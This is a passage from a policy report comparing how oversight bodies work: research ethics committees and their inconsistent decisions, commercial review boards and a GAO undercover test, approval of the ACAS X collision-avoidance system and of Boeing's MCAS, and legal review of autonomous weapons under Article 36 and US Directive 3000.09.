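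The HRA later ran exercises called Shared Ethical Debates, in which up to twenty committees reviewed the same real application. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises. One application was to test Chinese herbs as a treatment for recurrent urinary infections, and the other was to test boxes in which newborn babies could sleep beside their parents.

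In these exercises, the committees knew they were being tested and could not question the researchers, who in real reviews often settle an objection with a short answer. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) avoided both problems in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. With the HRA's help, they sent the same application to 12 committees, whose members believed it was an ordinary one, and answered the committees' questions in person, by telephone or in writing.

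Their trial concerned a bowel disease that affects about one in twenty very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it. Some British hospitals stop milk feeds while a premature baby has a blood transfusion, and others continue them. Nobody knows which is safer. The researchers wanted to randomly assign about 4,500 babies to one practice or the other, and to enrol every eligible baby whose parents did not opt out.

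The last column below is the chance that two committees picked at random from the exercise would have disagreed about whether to reject.

| Application | Committees | Rejections | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbs | 15 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleeping boxes | 20 | 5 | 39% |
| Feeding during transfusion | 12 | 3 | 41% |

If every committee had tossed a coin, the chance would have been 50 per cent. The figures for the herbs and the boxes probably overstate the disagreement, because some committees might have relented after talking to the researchers. This does not apply to the feeding trial, because the three committees that rejected it had the chance to ask questions. All three rejected it because of the opt-out, which one called "recruitment without consent".

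The committees disagreed much more about what needed fixing. Trace and Kolstoe counted 130 separate concerns about the herbal study, only eight of which came from more than half the committees. In the three exercises, 23 to 35 per cent of an average committee's concerns were shared by most committees. Many of the rest were about wording in leaflets and forms. For example, ten of the 12 committees in the feeding trial objected to the parents' leaflet, mostly to a sentence suggesting that babies outside the trial might be at more risk. All nine that approved the trial accepted a milder version. Differences like these take up researchers' time but rarely decide whether a study goes ahead.

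### Is the variation local judgment?

Some variation between committees' decisions is desirable. A hospital whose patients speak many languages may need different consent forms, and a clinic without intensive care may be the wrong place to test a risky drug. Vanessa Warren, who helped lead a recent Australian comparison of ethics committees, defends such differences in the Australian Research Data Commons' *Same Data, Different Decisions*. The Commons supported the study. Warren wants committees to stay sensitive to local culture while working from the same ethical and legal framework.

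If local knowledge explained most of the disagreement, it should appear in the committees' letters. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) examined the 54 letters that the three Midlands committees wrote about their 18 applications. Informed consent came up most often and community considerations least often. The three committees served adjoining counties, so they had little reason to differ on local grounds. The objection to opting out in the feeding trial was not local either, since it would apply equally in Leeds or London.

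Moral disagreement is a better defence of variation between committees than local knowledge. Conscientious people can differ over whether parents must actively agree before a hospital assigns their baby to one of two routine treatments. A national rule would end the inconsistency by overruling some of them, and might impose the worse answer. This defence fits the feeding trial well, since the committees that refused it gave a clear, principled reason. It fits the other exercises less well. Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions had ended in different opinions. Part of the difference may be noise, since individuals also answer the same moral question differently at different times.

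Disagreement between committees, even when principled, is hard to defend to the people it affects. Parents whose baby was enrolled in a study by default would have little reason to care that the committee was sincere if the next committee on the list would have required researchers to ask them first.

### Precedent and persuasive voices

Stark observed meetings of American boards to find out how members reach decisions. Members often compared the study under review with earlier ones and handled it the same way. Stark calls these past decisions "local precedents". They make each board's own decisions more consistent, but can also make boards less consistent with one another. If two boards settle an early case differently, each can follow its own precedent for years and believe it is treating researchers fairly.

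Stark also studied whose views prevailed when members disagreed. Members appealed to scientific evidence, professional experience or everyday life, and some of these appeals were more persuasive than others. A doctor who has treated similar patients is in a stronger position than a lay member who speaks as a parent. Reserving a seat for a non-scientist may therefore change little, as with the lone lay member of the cardiac committee that Daniels discussed.

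Ethics committees could share their precedents. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends compiling summaries of decided cases so that decisions stay consistent when members change. The group that advises on access to confidential medical records in England and Wales already does this. Gale and colleagues wanted a searchable collection of past decisions for all British committees. McWhirter and Eckstein point out that Australian committees do not publish their decisions and need not offer researchers an appeal. Daniels and Sabin include both publication and appeal among their conditions for accountable decisions about health care.

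In late 2023 the HRA tried a new form of Shared Ethical Debate. It had found the old exercises slow and hard to fit into busy meetings, so it surveyed individual members online about payments to young people who take part in research. The 207 replies came back quickly and may help members form a common view. But a survey of individuals cannot show whether two committees would reach the same decision on the same application, which was the original purpose of the exercises.

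### Does review prevent harm?

Nobody knows how much harm the committees prevent. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections, the two federal agencies that oversee American boards, had assessed how well reviews protect participants. The agencies check whether boards follow the regulations, but they inspect few boards each year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, which would mean one visit every 17 years if spread evenly over all 2,300 boards. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year.

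The effectiveness of review boards is hard to measure because serious harm in research is fairly rare, boards share the job of preventing it with sponsors, doctors and regulators, and there is no similar group of risky studies that went ahead without review. Failures are easier to find than successes, since a board that stops a dangerous trial has no death to point to. Kutz describes a man of 47 who died in a 2002 trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas, after the board had failed to make sure that participants knew of serious side effects listed on the drug's warning label. After the GAO's report, federal officials asked an advisory committee how to measure effectiveness, and the committee sent its recommendation in October 2023 (SACHRP 2023).

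Review can also cause deaths by delaying useful research. The feeding researchers estimated that about 500 babies a year in Britain get the bowel disease, which implies roughly 167 deaths. If the trial had shown how to prevent a tenth of the cases (an invented figure), each year of delay would have led to about 17 more deaths. The median wait Green reported was more than nine months.

Even so, the public seems reassured by the committees. When the HRA held a public dialogue after the pandemic, many participants learned for the first time what the committees do, and HVM's report on the discussions describes their reaction as "surprised relief". They praised the committees' independence and their mix of professionals and lay people. They also wanted more diverse committees and said that ongoing checks on studies would reassure them greatly, according to HRA's *Think Ethics Public Dialogue*.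 This is legitimacy in the sociological sense, and it rests on who the members are and how they work because there are hardly any results to judge.

### Commercial boards and the fictitious device

American boards used to belong to the universities and hospitals where the research took place. Independent boards, many of them run for profit, now review much of it for a fee. GAO found that their share of the drug research in FDA records rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. The number of independent boards fell over the same period as companies merged, partly because of private-equity investment. Two large groups, WCG and Advarra, grew through such mergers.

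A sponsor can choose its board, so a board that refuses too many studies, or takes too long, may lose customers. When the GAO's report came out, Senator Warren's office (2023) said that the private-equity takeover had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. University boards have a conflict too, because their employer wants the research grant. No one has shown that commercial boards protect people less well, and no one could without a measure of protection. Refusal rates would not settle the question. England's public committees rejected 4 per cent of the drug trials that they had first sent back with questions, and gave final approval to 94 per cent.

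The best-known evidence against commercial review is an undercover test by the GAO. Its investigators invented a company, a researcher with forged credentials, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They designed the device to match the FDA's published examples of significant risk, kept parts of the protocol vague, and sent it to three independent boards.

One board unanimously approved the study after minor edits and described it in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told this board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and nobody there checked the claim in the FDA's public database. The other two boards asked such thorough questions that the investigators gave up. An employee of one called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other described it as the riskiest thing the board had ever seen.

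Medical Device Daily (2009) identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, a for-profit company that has since closed. Coast's representative told Congress that the company was the victim of an "elaborate scheme". Boards are not set up to detect forgery, so the complaint has some force. But checking a database takes minutes, and the other boards found the study dangerous without discovering that it was fake.

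The Government Accountability Office (GAO) chose three boards that seemed to require little initial paperwork, so the one approval does not show how often boards fail in general. The two boards that did not approve the study were also independent boards that charged fees, so a fee alone does not make a board careless. The test is better evidence of what a sponsor could do by looking for the weakest board.

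The GAO's investigators also set up a fake ethics board, with invented officials and a mailbox instead of an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked the board to approve a new site for trials that involved invasive surgery. The federal health department had registered the board through an online form. Officials told the GAO that they did not check whether the information in registrations was true.

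### One board for many hospitals

The United States has moved towards a single board for each study. The NIH announced in 2016 that it expected one board to review any study it paid for at several sites. Since 2020, the requirement has covered most research that the federal health department supports at more than one institution. In 2022, the FDA was considering a similar rule for the research it regulates. Researchers expected commercial boards to benefit because those boards have the most experience reviewing for many sites.

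The change should save time, and some earlier evidence suggests it does. Wagner and colleagues (2010) found that reviews finished about 34 days sooner and took research staff about six fewer hours at sites that used the National Cancer Institute's central board than at sites that relied on their own. However, sites had chosen whether to join, so the better organised ones may have joined first. Britain has long used one committee for studies at several sites. In 2023–24 the English committees took a median of 30 days to reach a final opinion, not counting the time researchers spent preparing their answers. *Human Research Protections during Emergencies* finds that the evidence is still limited for reviews in disasters and epidemics, where speed matters most.

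A single board guarantees that every hospital in a study gets the same answer, but it does not make that answer more predictable. Twelve separate reviews would have allowed the feeding trial at nine hospitals and stopped it at three, while one review by a randomly chosen board from those twelve would have had a 75 per cent chance of allowing it everywhere and a 25 per cent chance of stopping it everywhere. Gale and colleagues note that Britain's single approval largely hides the inconsistency between committees, since no second committee sees the application.

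A rejected applicant in Britain can also try another committee. If the second decision is independent of the first, the trial's chance of approval rises from 75 to about 94 per cent (1 − 0.25²). The permissive committees then largely set the standard, even if they are no better at judging risk.

### Research on AI, and AI in review

Much AI research never comes before an ethics board. Under the American regulation, a project counts as research on human subjects only if the researchers interact with living people or use information that could identify them. A company could train a triage score on thousands of anonymous hospital records without a board's approval, even though the choice of which outcome to predict would already be built into the software.

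Records that could identify people do need review, and committees reach different decisions about them. The Australian comparison used a mock application to reuse an earlier trial's data on the quality of life of premature babies' parents in new research. Developers of medical AI also get much of their data through reuse. The researchers approached more than 180 review bodies, and 18 returned a decision. Some approved the application, some rejected it and many asked for changes or more information. National guidance allows reuse without fresh consent if contacting people again would be "impracticable", but committees could take that to mean impossible, expensive or merely burdensome. ARDC released the project's toolkit for committees and researchers in 2026.

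Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) proposed that committees use language models, trained on the ethics literature and an institution's own records, to screen applications and check whether a decision fits earlier ones. They called for pilot studies to test this. A model trained on one board's files would probably make that board's decisions more consistent but also repeat any mistaken precedent. Giving the model many boards' decisions on the same application would at least show members where other boards disagree.

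## Aircraft collision avoidance and flight-control software

Two airliners about to collide need compatible rules, so aviation regulators approve collision-avoidance software to a common world standard. The newest system, ACAS X, directs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and its approval has so far been a qualified success. Regulators also approved MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes in which 346 people died.

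### How ACAS X chooses an instruction

The US Congress required collision-avoidance equipment on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, near Los Angeles, in 1986. The resulting system, TCAS, projects each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies a large set of hand-written rules. These rules are hard to change, and the latest revision took nearly six years. In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began research on a replacement whose rules a computer would calculate. The version for airliners is called ACAS Xa.

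Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the method. Engineers supply a probabilistic model of an encounter, which covers how quickly pilots respond and how the other aircraft might move. They also supply a cost function, which puts a price on each bad event. The computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, calculating the expected cost of every instruction in millions of situations. It stores the results in a table, which the aircraft uses once a second:

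1. The system estimates the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time left before they are too close horizontally, and which instruction is already in force.
2. It looks up the cost of each possible instruction. Because the sensors are imperfect, it averages over the situations the aircraft might be in.
3. It issues the instruction with the lowest expected cost, which is usually none.

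*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) lists the costs used in a prototype. A near-collision here means two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near-collision | 1 |
| Issuing an alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing it, for example from climb to descend | 0.01 |
| Strengthening it | 0.009 |
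| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

If later costs and the option of waiting are left aside, an alert is worthwhile when

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > 0.01

where *p*₀ is the chance of a near-collision without the alert and *p*₁ the chance with it. The system therefore stays silent unless an alert would cut the danger by more than one percentage point. At a cost of 0.002 it would speak up for a fifth of that, and pilots would hear many more needless alerts. Those have dangers of their own, because pilots may stop obeying, or climb towards a third aircraft.

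In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for climbing, so the prototype ordered a descent. A slightly higher alert cost would have delayed the order by at least a second. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", which is reasonable in a prototype. Three years later, an FAA contractor was still using the ratio of 100 to 1 to explain the system at a safety conference, and said, "We can play with these relative weights" (Rosenkrans 2014, *ACAS X*).

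The table ignores how many people are on board, so a near-collision between two full airliners carries the same penalty as one between an airliner and a light aircraft. This seldom matters with two aircraft, since everyone on both is in danger together, but it can matter with three. ACAS X then compares instructions by the worst result each gives with any single intruder. If climbing carries a 30 per cent risk of a near-collision with each of two other aircraft, while descending carries 40 per cent with one and 5 per cent with the other, the system climbs because 30 is lower than 40, although descending would give fewer expected near-collisions (0.45 against 0.6). German carmakers face the same choice between the fewest victims and the lowest risk for the person worst off, which the ACAS X engineers made once for every airline.

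### Who set the costs

The FAA paid for the work, and engineers at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did most of the tuning. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team produced nine versions in fifteen months. The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite.

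An infinite cost means that the system will not issue a second reversal, however likely a collision has become. A good argument for this is that no crew could follow ten contradictory orders. But the team could not derive the cost from radar data. It had to judge how much protection to give up in a few encounters so that pilots would trust the system in all the others. It made a similar judgment about telling pilots to cross another aircraft's altitude, which is sometimes the safest option but which pilots are reluctant to do.

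Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, then reviewed the design. Their joint committees work by consensus and include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. RTCA (2021) published a 2020 agenda for the drone version that lists the comments by priority and records "No Non-Concurs", meaning that nobody had lodged a blocking objection. Manufacturers and airlines have commercial interests, but pilots have an unusually strong reason to resist undue industry influence over the committees, because they fly on the aircraft themselves.

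RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018) are 1,366 pages long and for sale. They include the logic as computer code, and every manufacturer loads the same table. Aircraft therefore use the same rule the committees approved, which cannot be said of most written policies that programmers later turn into software.

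### Near-collisions that the system causes

Regulators measure the safety of a collision avoidance system by its risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose 100 encounters would end in a near-collision without the system. The system prevents 90 of these, but its instructions cause two near-collisions between aircraft that would otherwise have passed each other safely. The risk ratio is (10 + 2) ÷ 100 = 0.12.

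The people in those two new near-collisions would have been safer without the system, and are different from the people in the 90 encounters it resolved. Holland and colleagues published separate figures for the two kinds of failure, converted here to rates per 10,000 near-collisions without any system.

| Near-collisions | TCAS | ACAS X (2013 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Not prevented | 190 | 67 |
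| Newly caused | 162 | 81 |
| Published total | 360 | 148 |

(The two TCAS figures add up to slightly less than the published total.) ACAS X halved the number of near-collisions that the system itself causes. It reduced other near-collisions even more, so the system now causes more than half of those that remain.

Many people think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If each new near-collision counts *w* times as much as one the system failed to prevent, ACAS X is still better than no system as long as

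67 + 81*w* < 10,000

which holds for any *w* below about 123. It is better than TCAS whatever *w* is. Before a flight, nearly every passenger gains from it, so the German ethics commission's comparison with vaccination fits aircraft much better than it fits a car that swerves towards a lone pedestrian.

The trade is therefore easy to defend, but few people outside aviation had a chance to question it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) held a public consultation from May to August 2023, five years after the committees had settled the design. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) invited comments from all interested parties, but its list of affected stakeholders includes only air traffic services, airlines, manufacturers and authorities, not passengers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then allowed airlines to use ACAS Xa instead of the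 latest TCAS. Its stated reasons are the international standard and technical progress, and they do not mention near-collisions that the system causes.

### Simulations and flight tests

Lincoln Laboratory built its main test from nine months of American radar records, which it turned into a statistical model that can generate millions of realistic encounters. It also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had sounded an alert. In the 2013 results, ACAS X had a risk ratio 59 per cent lower than TCAS's.

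An independent European evaluation found a smaller benefit. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. When pilots obeyed, the newer system was 16 to 24 per cent safer than TCAS, and it issued about 60 per cent fewer instructions. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS did slightly better if both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. EUROCONTROL still recommended approval, because the gains elsewhere were about ten times as large as this loss. The American and European studies used different versions of the system and different encounters, so their results could differ without either being wrong. Even so, the difference is a reason for regulators to seek more than the designers' own estimate.

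Real flights cannot measure such small risks. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), who include several of the system's designers, report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that test crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two main campaigns, followed by nine months of ordinary airline-type operations. These flights helped to check the simulator and gather pilots' opinions of the alerts, and they led to software changes. But the estimate of how many collisions ACAS X will prevent still depends on simulated pilots behaving like real ones.

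### What the approval of TCAS missed at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS instructed the airliner to climb and the cargo plane to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see these instructions, told the airliner to descend, and its crew obeyed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

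Kochenderfer and colleagues conclude that TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected the airliner's descent and directed the cargo plane to climb instead. Specialists had identified this weakness in 2000. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS. A corrected version did not become compulsory for all large aircraft in Europe until December 2015.

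German investigators also blamed the rules around the software, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether a crew should obey TCAS or the controller. The designers had assumed that pilots would respond five seconds after each instruction, at a set rate, but many do not. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* found that these departures from the expected response were reducing the system's safety benefit. Regulators had approved the equipment, but the danger came from the way the equipment, two crews and a controller interacted.

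Pilots must now give the system's instruction priority, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once its crew reports receiving one. ACAS X also accounts for a range of pilot responses. This seems to have worked, at least in simulation, where EUROCONTROL found that ACAS X's advantage over TCAS rose to about 47 per cent when one of the pilots ignored the instruction.

TCAS cannot prevent some collisions. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people and ending nine years without a mid-air collision involving an airliner. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS worked as designed. It does not order pilots to climb or descend so close to the ground.

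### MCAS and the first safety assessment

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The original design acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when two different kinds of sensor showed a problem, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It could then move the tail by 2.5 degrees, repeatedly, and relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air.

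Under American rules, the permitted rate of a failure depends on how much harm it could do. A "major" failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one must be rarer than once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, partly because it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react and called the outcome catastrophic. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it would have needed a second sensor.

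On 29 October 2018 a miscalibrated sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. In December the FAA calculated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. The agency had already reminded pilots how to disconnect the tail's motor, and it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

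### Boeing employees with the FAA's authority

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of some 40 people supervised them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. The employees knew the aircraft far better than any official could, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

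The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the engineers responsible for certifying it and the officials who decided what pilots should be taught did not. The training officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to avoid compulsory simulator training, and had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

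The official inquiries disagreed on how much of this to blame on delegation:

- Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, among them the single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and poor maintenance.
- A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions concluded in October 2019 that extensive delegation need not compromise safety, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently.
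- A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020 as an effective system that needed improvement.
- The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee found in September 2020 that delegation had created conflicts of interest. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging on other safety questions.

The regulators' panel has the stronger argument. With so few staff, the FAA had to delegate some work, and a government engineer given the 2016 figures might also have accepted four seconds as a reasonable reaction time. But delegation allowed a function to become four times as powerful without the responsible officials hearing of it. Several of Boeing's authorised employees knew about the ten-second test, and House investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. The overruling of the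 specialists is stronger evidence of capture, because the FAA's own staff had found a problem and lost the argument to the company they regulated.

### Delegation after the 2020 reform law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's command, and about significant changes to such a system. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the approval of critical design features. It must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with these employees face fines.

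An expert panel created by the law interviewed more than 250 Boeing employees and reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised so that managers had fewer opportunities to put pressure on the authorised employees, but the experts found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the choice of whom to lay off. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The failure was in manufacturing rather than design, but accident investigators also criticised the FAA's inspections and audits.

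The FAA has since taken back some tasks and returned others, and it supervises the work it still delegates more closely. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority for three years, and from that September Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Two more versions of the MAX, years behind schedule, were still waiting for approval at the end of 2025, which suggests that the FAA had become harder to satisfy. The law's effect on design approvals is hard to measure, because when an official catches a flaw like the one in MCAS in the design documents, there is no accident to count.

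### Rules for machine-learned functions

Engineers must normally be able to trace every piece of code in aviation software to a written requirement. ACAS X was harder to fit to this standard because nobody wrote its millions of table entries by hand, but examiners can look up any entry, which they can't do with a neural network. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the ACAS X table in much less memory, and have mathematically proved facts about how these networks behave. For example, they can check that a network will always issue a climb command when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below.

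The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, is a nonbinding plan. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in flight. The FAA expects to begin with the first kind, in uses where a failure would do little harm, and to apply its existing methods where it can. Systems that keep learning in flight would pose a harder version of the problem raised by the FDA's change plans, because no one could test each new version before passengers depended on it.

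In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and it took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but excludes systems that act without human supervision. Applicants would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the model on data not used to train it. They would also have to provide evidence that users can understand what the system is doing, and an assessment of its ethical effects.

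Both agencies concentrate on whether a learned function does what its designers specified. For a collision-avoidance network, the specification would include the cost function, so proving that the network matches it would not test the penalty the engineers had assigned to an alert. EASA's ethical assessment is the most natural place to examine that penalty. It would help if applicants had to publish the cost function's penalties there, together with the number of near-collisions they expect their system to cause.

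## Legal review of autonomous weapons

A government that reviews a new weapon is usually approving its own purchase, whereas the FAA is a separate organisation from the manufacturers whose aircraft it approves, even if Boeing's employees do much of the checking. International law requires most states to review new weapons. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and the United States requires a second review for some of them. Both reviews take place almost entirely inside the government that wants the weapon.

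### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In practice, reviewers ask:

1. Does a treaty ban this type of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers?
2. Would it cause unnecessary suffering?
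3. Is it indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it at a military target or limit its effects?
4. Can troops use it as planned and still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions?

A weapon can pass review with restrictions on its use. Reviewers might allow a drone that recognises warships to be used on the open sea, but not in a harbour full of fishing boats.

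More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974. Researchers have generally found about twenty or fewer states with a standing review procedure. The true number may be higher, because the Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews or even to disclose that they conduct them.

Some governments share their review methods voluntarily. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva, the third that Australia had convened, at which officials described how their countries conduct reviews. Such meetings may improve the reviews, but outsiders do not learn from them which weapons passed.

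### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the American rules on autonomous weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department updated it in January 2023. A weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, although many people believe that the directive requires one.

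The directive adds two rounds of senior review to the usual checks:

1. **Sorting.** The organisation that wants the weapon works out whether it needs senior review. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by a person are exempt. So are some defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and some non-lethal weapons for use against equipment. Cyber weapons are outside the directive.
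2. **Before formal development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must find that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and guards against failure and tampering. They also need a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review.
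3. **Before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research, and the other two officials decide again. They must find that realistic tests have shown the weapon to be reliable, that operators have proper training and can understand its controls, and that lawyers have completed their review.
4. **Waiver.** The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of these requirements "in cases of urgent military need", but not the legal review.

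A working group advises on which weapons need senior review and supports the officials who decide. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that its members come from the department's policy, research, acquisition, AI, testing and legal offices and from the Joint Staff. They bring a wide range of expertise, but all work for the defense secretary. The testing office is the most independent of these offices, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

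### No known approvals or refusals

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was still unclear whether any had. It suggested that no proposed weapon might have met the conditions for review, or that the department might have granted waivers. The prospect of review may also have discouraged officers from proposing such weapons at all. CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous", and such rigor could well have that effect. But a lack of reviews would also be expected if the exemptions covered nearly everything the armed forces wanted.

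No approval or refusal under the directive appears to have become public since. Congress receives some information, because a December 2024 law requires the department to report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

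The new version may well be looser. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon now wants its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In early 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials received deadlines for setting it up two months later. A department moving this quickly is likely to cite urgent military need more often.

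### What the reviewers approve

Suppose a drone searches two places for military vehicles and attacks everything it identifies as one. It recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones.

| | Front line | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 200 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 200 | 1,980 |
| Military vehicles attacked | 190 | 19 |
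| Civilian vehicles attacked | 2 | about 20 |
| Share of attacks that hit civilians | 1% | 51% |

The drone is equally accurate in both places, yet half of its attacks in the town hit civilians. Approving its accuracy therefore does little to limit civilian harm unless reviewers also restrict where commanders may send it.

They could also examine how sure the drone must be before it attacks. If attacking a civilian vehicle is *w* times as bad as letting a military one escape, the drone should attack only when the probability *p* that the vehicle is military satisfies

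*p* > *w* ÷ (1 + *w*)

A threshold of 80 per cent implies a *w* of 4, and one of 95 per cent implies 19. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it does not specify how certain they must be. Harm to civilians near a real target must not be "excessive" compared with the expected military advantage, but the law sets no figure for this either.

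Lawyers usually leave that judgment to the commander, who knows what a particular attack is meant to achieve. With an autonomous weapon, an engineer may already have made part of the judgment by setting the threshold. The commander then decides where to send the drone, but may not know whether it treats a civilian vehicle as 4 or 19 times as important as a military one. Neither Article 36 nor the directive requires anyone to approve that number itself, although careful reviewers might ask about it.

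A commander's orders can determine which category a weapon belongs to. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A change of policy could therefore let such a weapon choose its own targets without any change to the machine.

### The case for secrecy

An enemy who knew a drone's threshold for identifying targets could disguise its vehicles to stay below it. Test results might also reveal which weather, camouflage or jamming defeats the sensors. Military lawyers and testers understand these conditions better than a citizens' panel would. Armed forces also have their own reason to want reliable weapons, since a weapon that misidentifies targets can kill their own troops.

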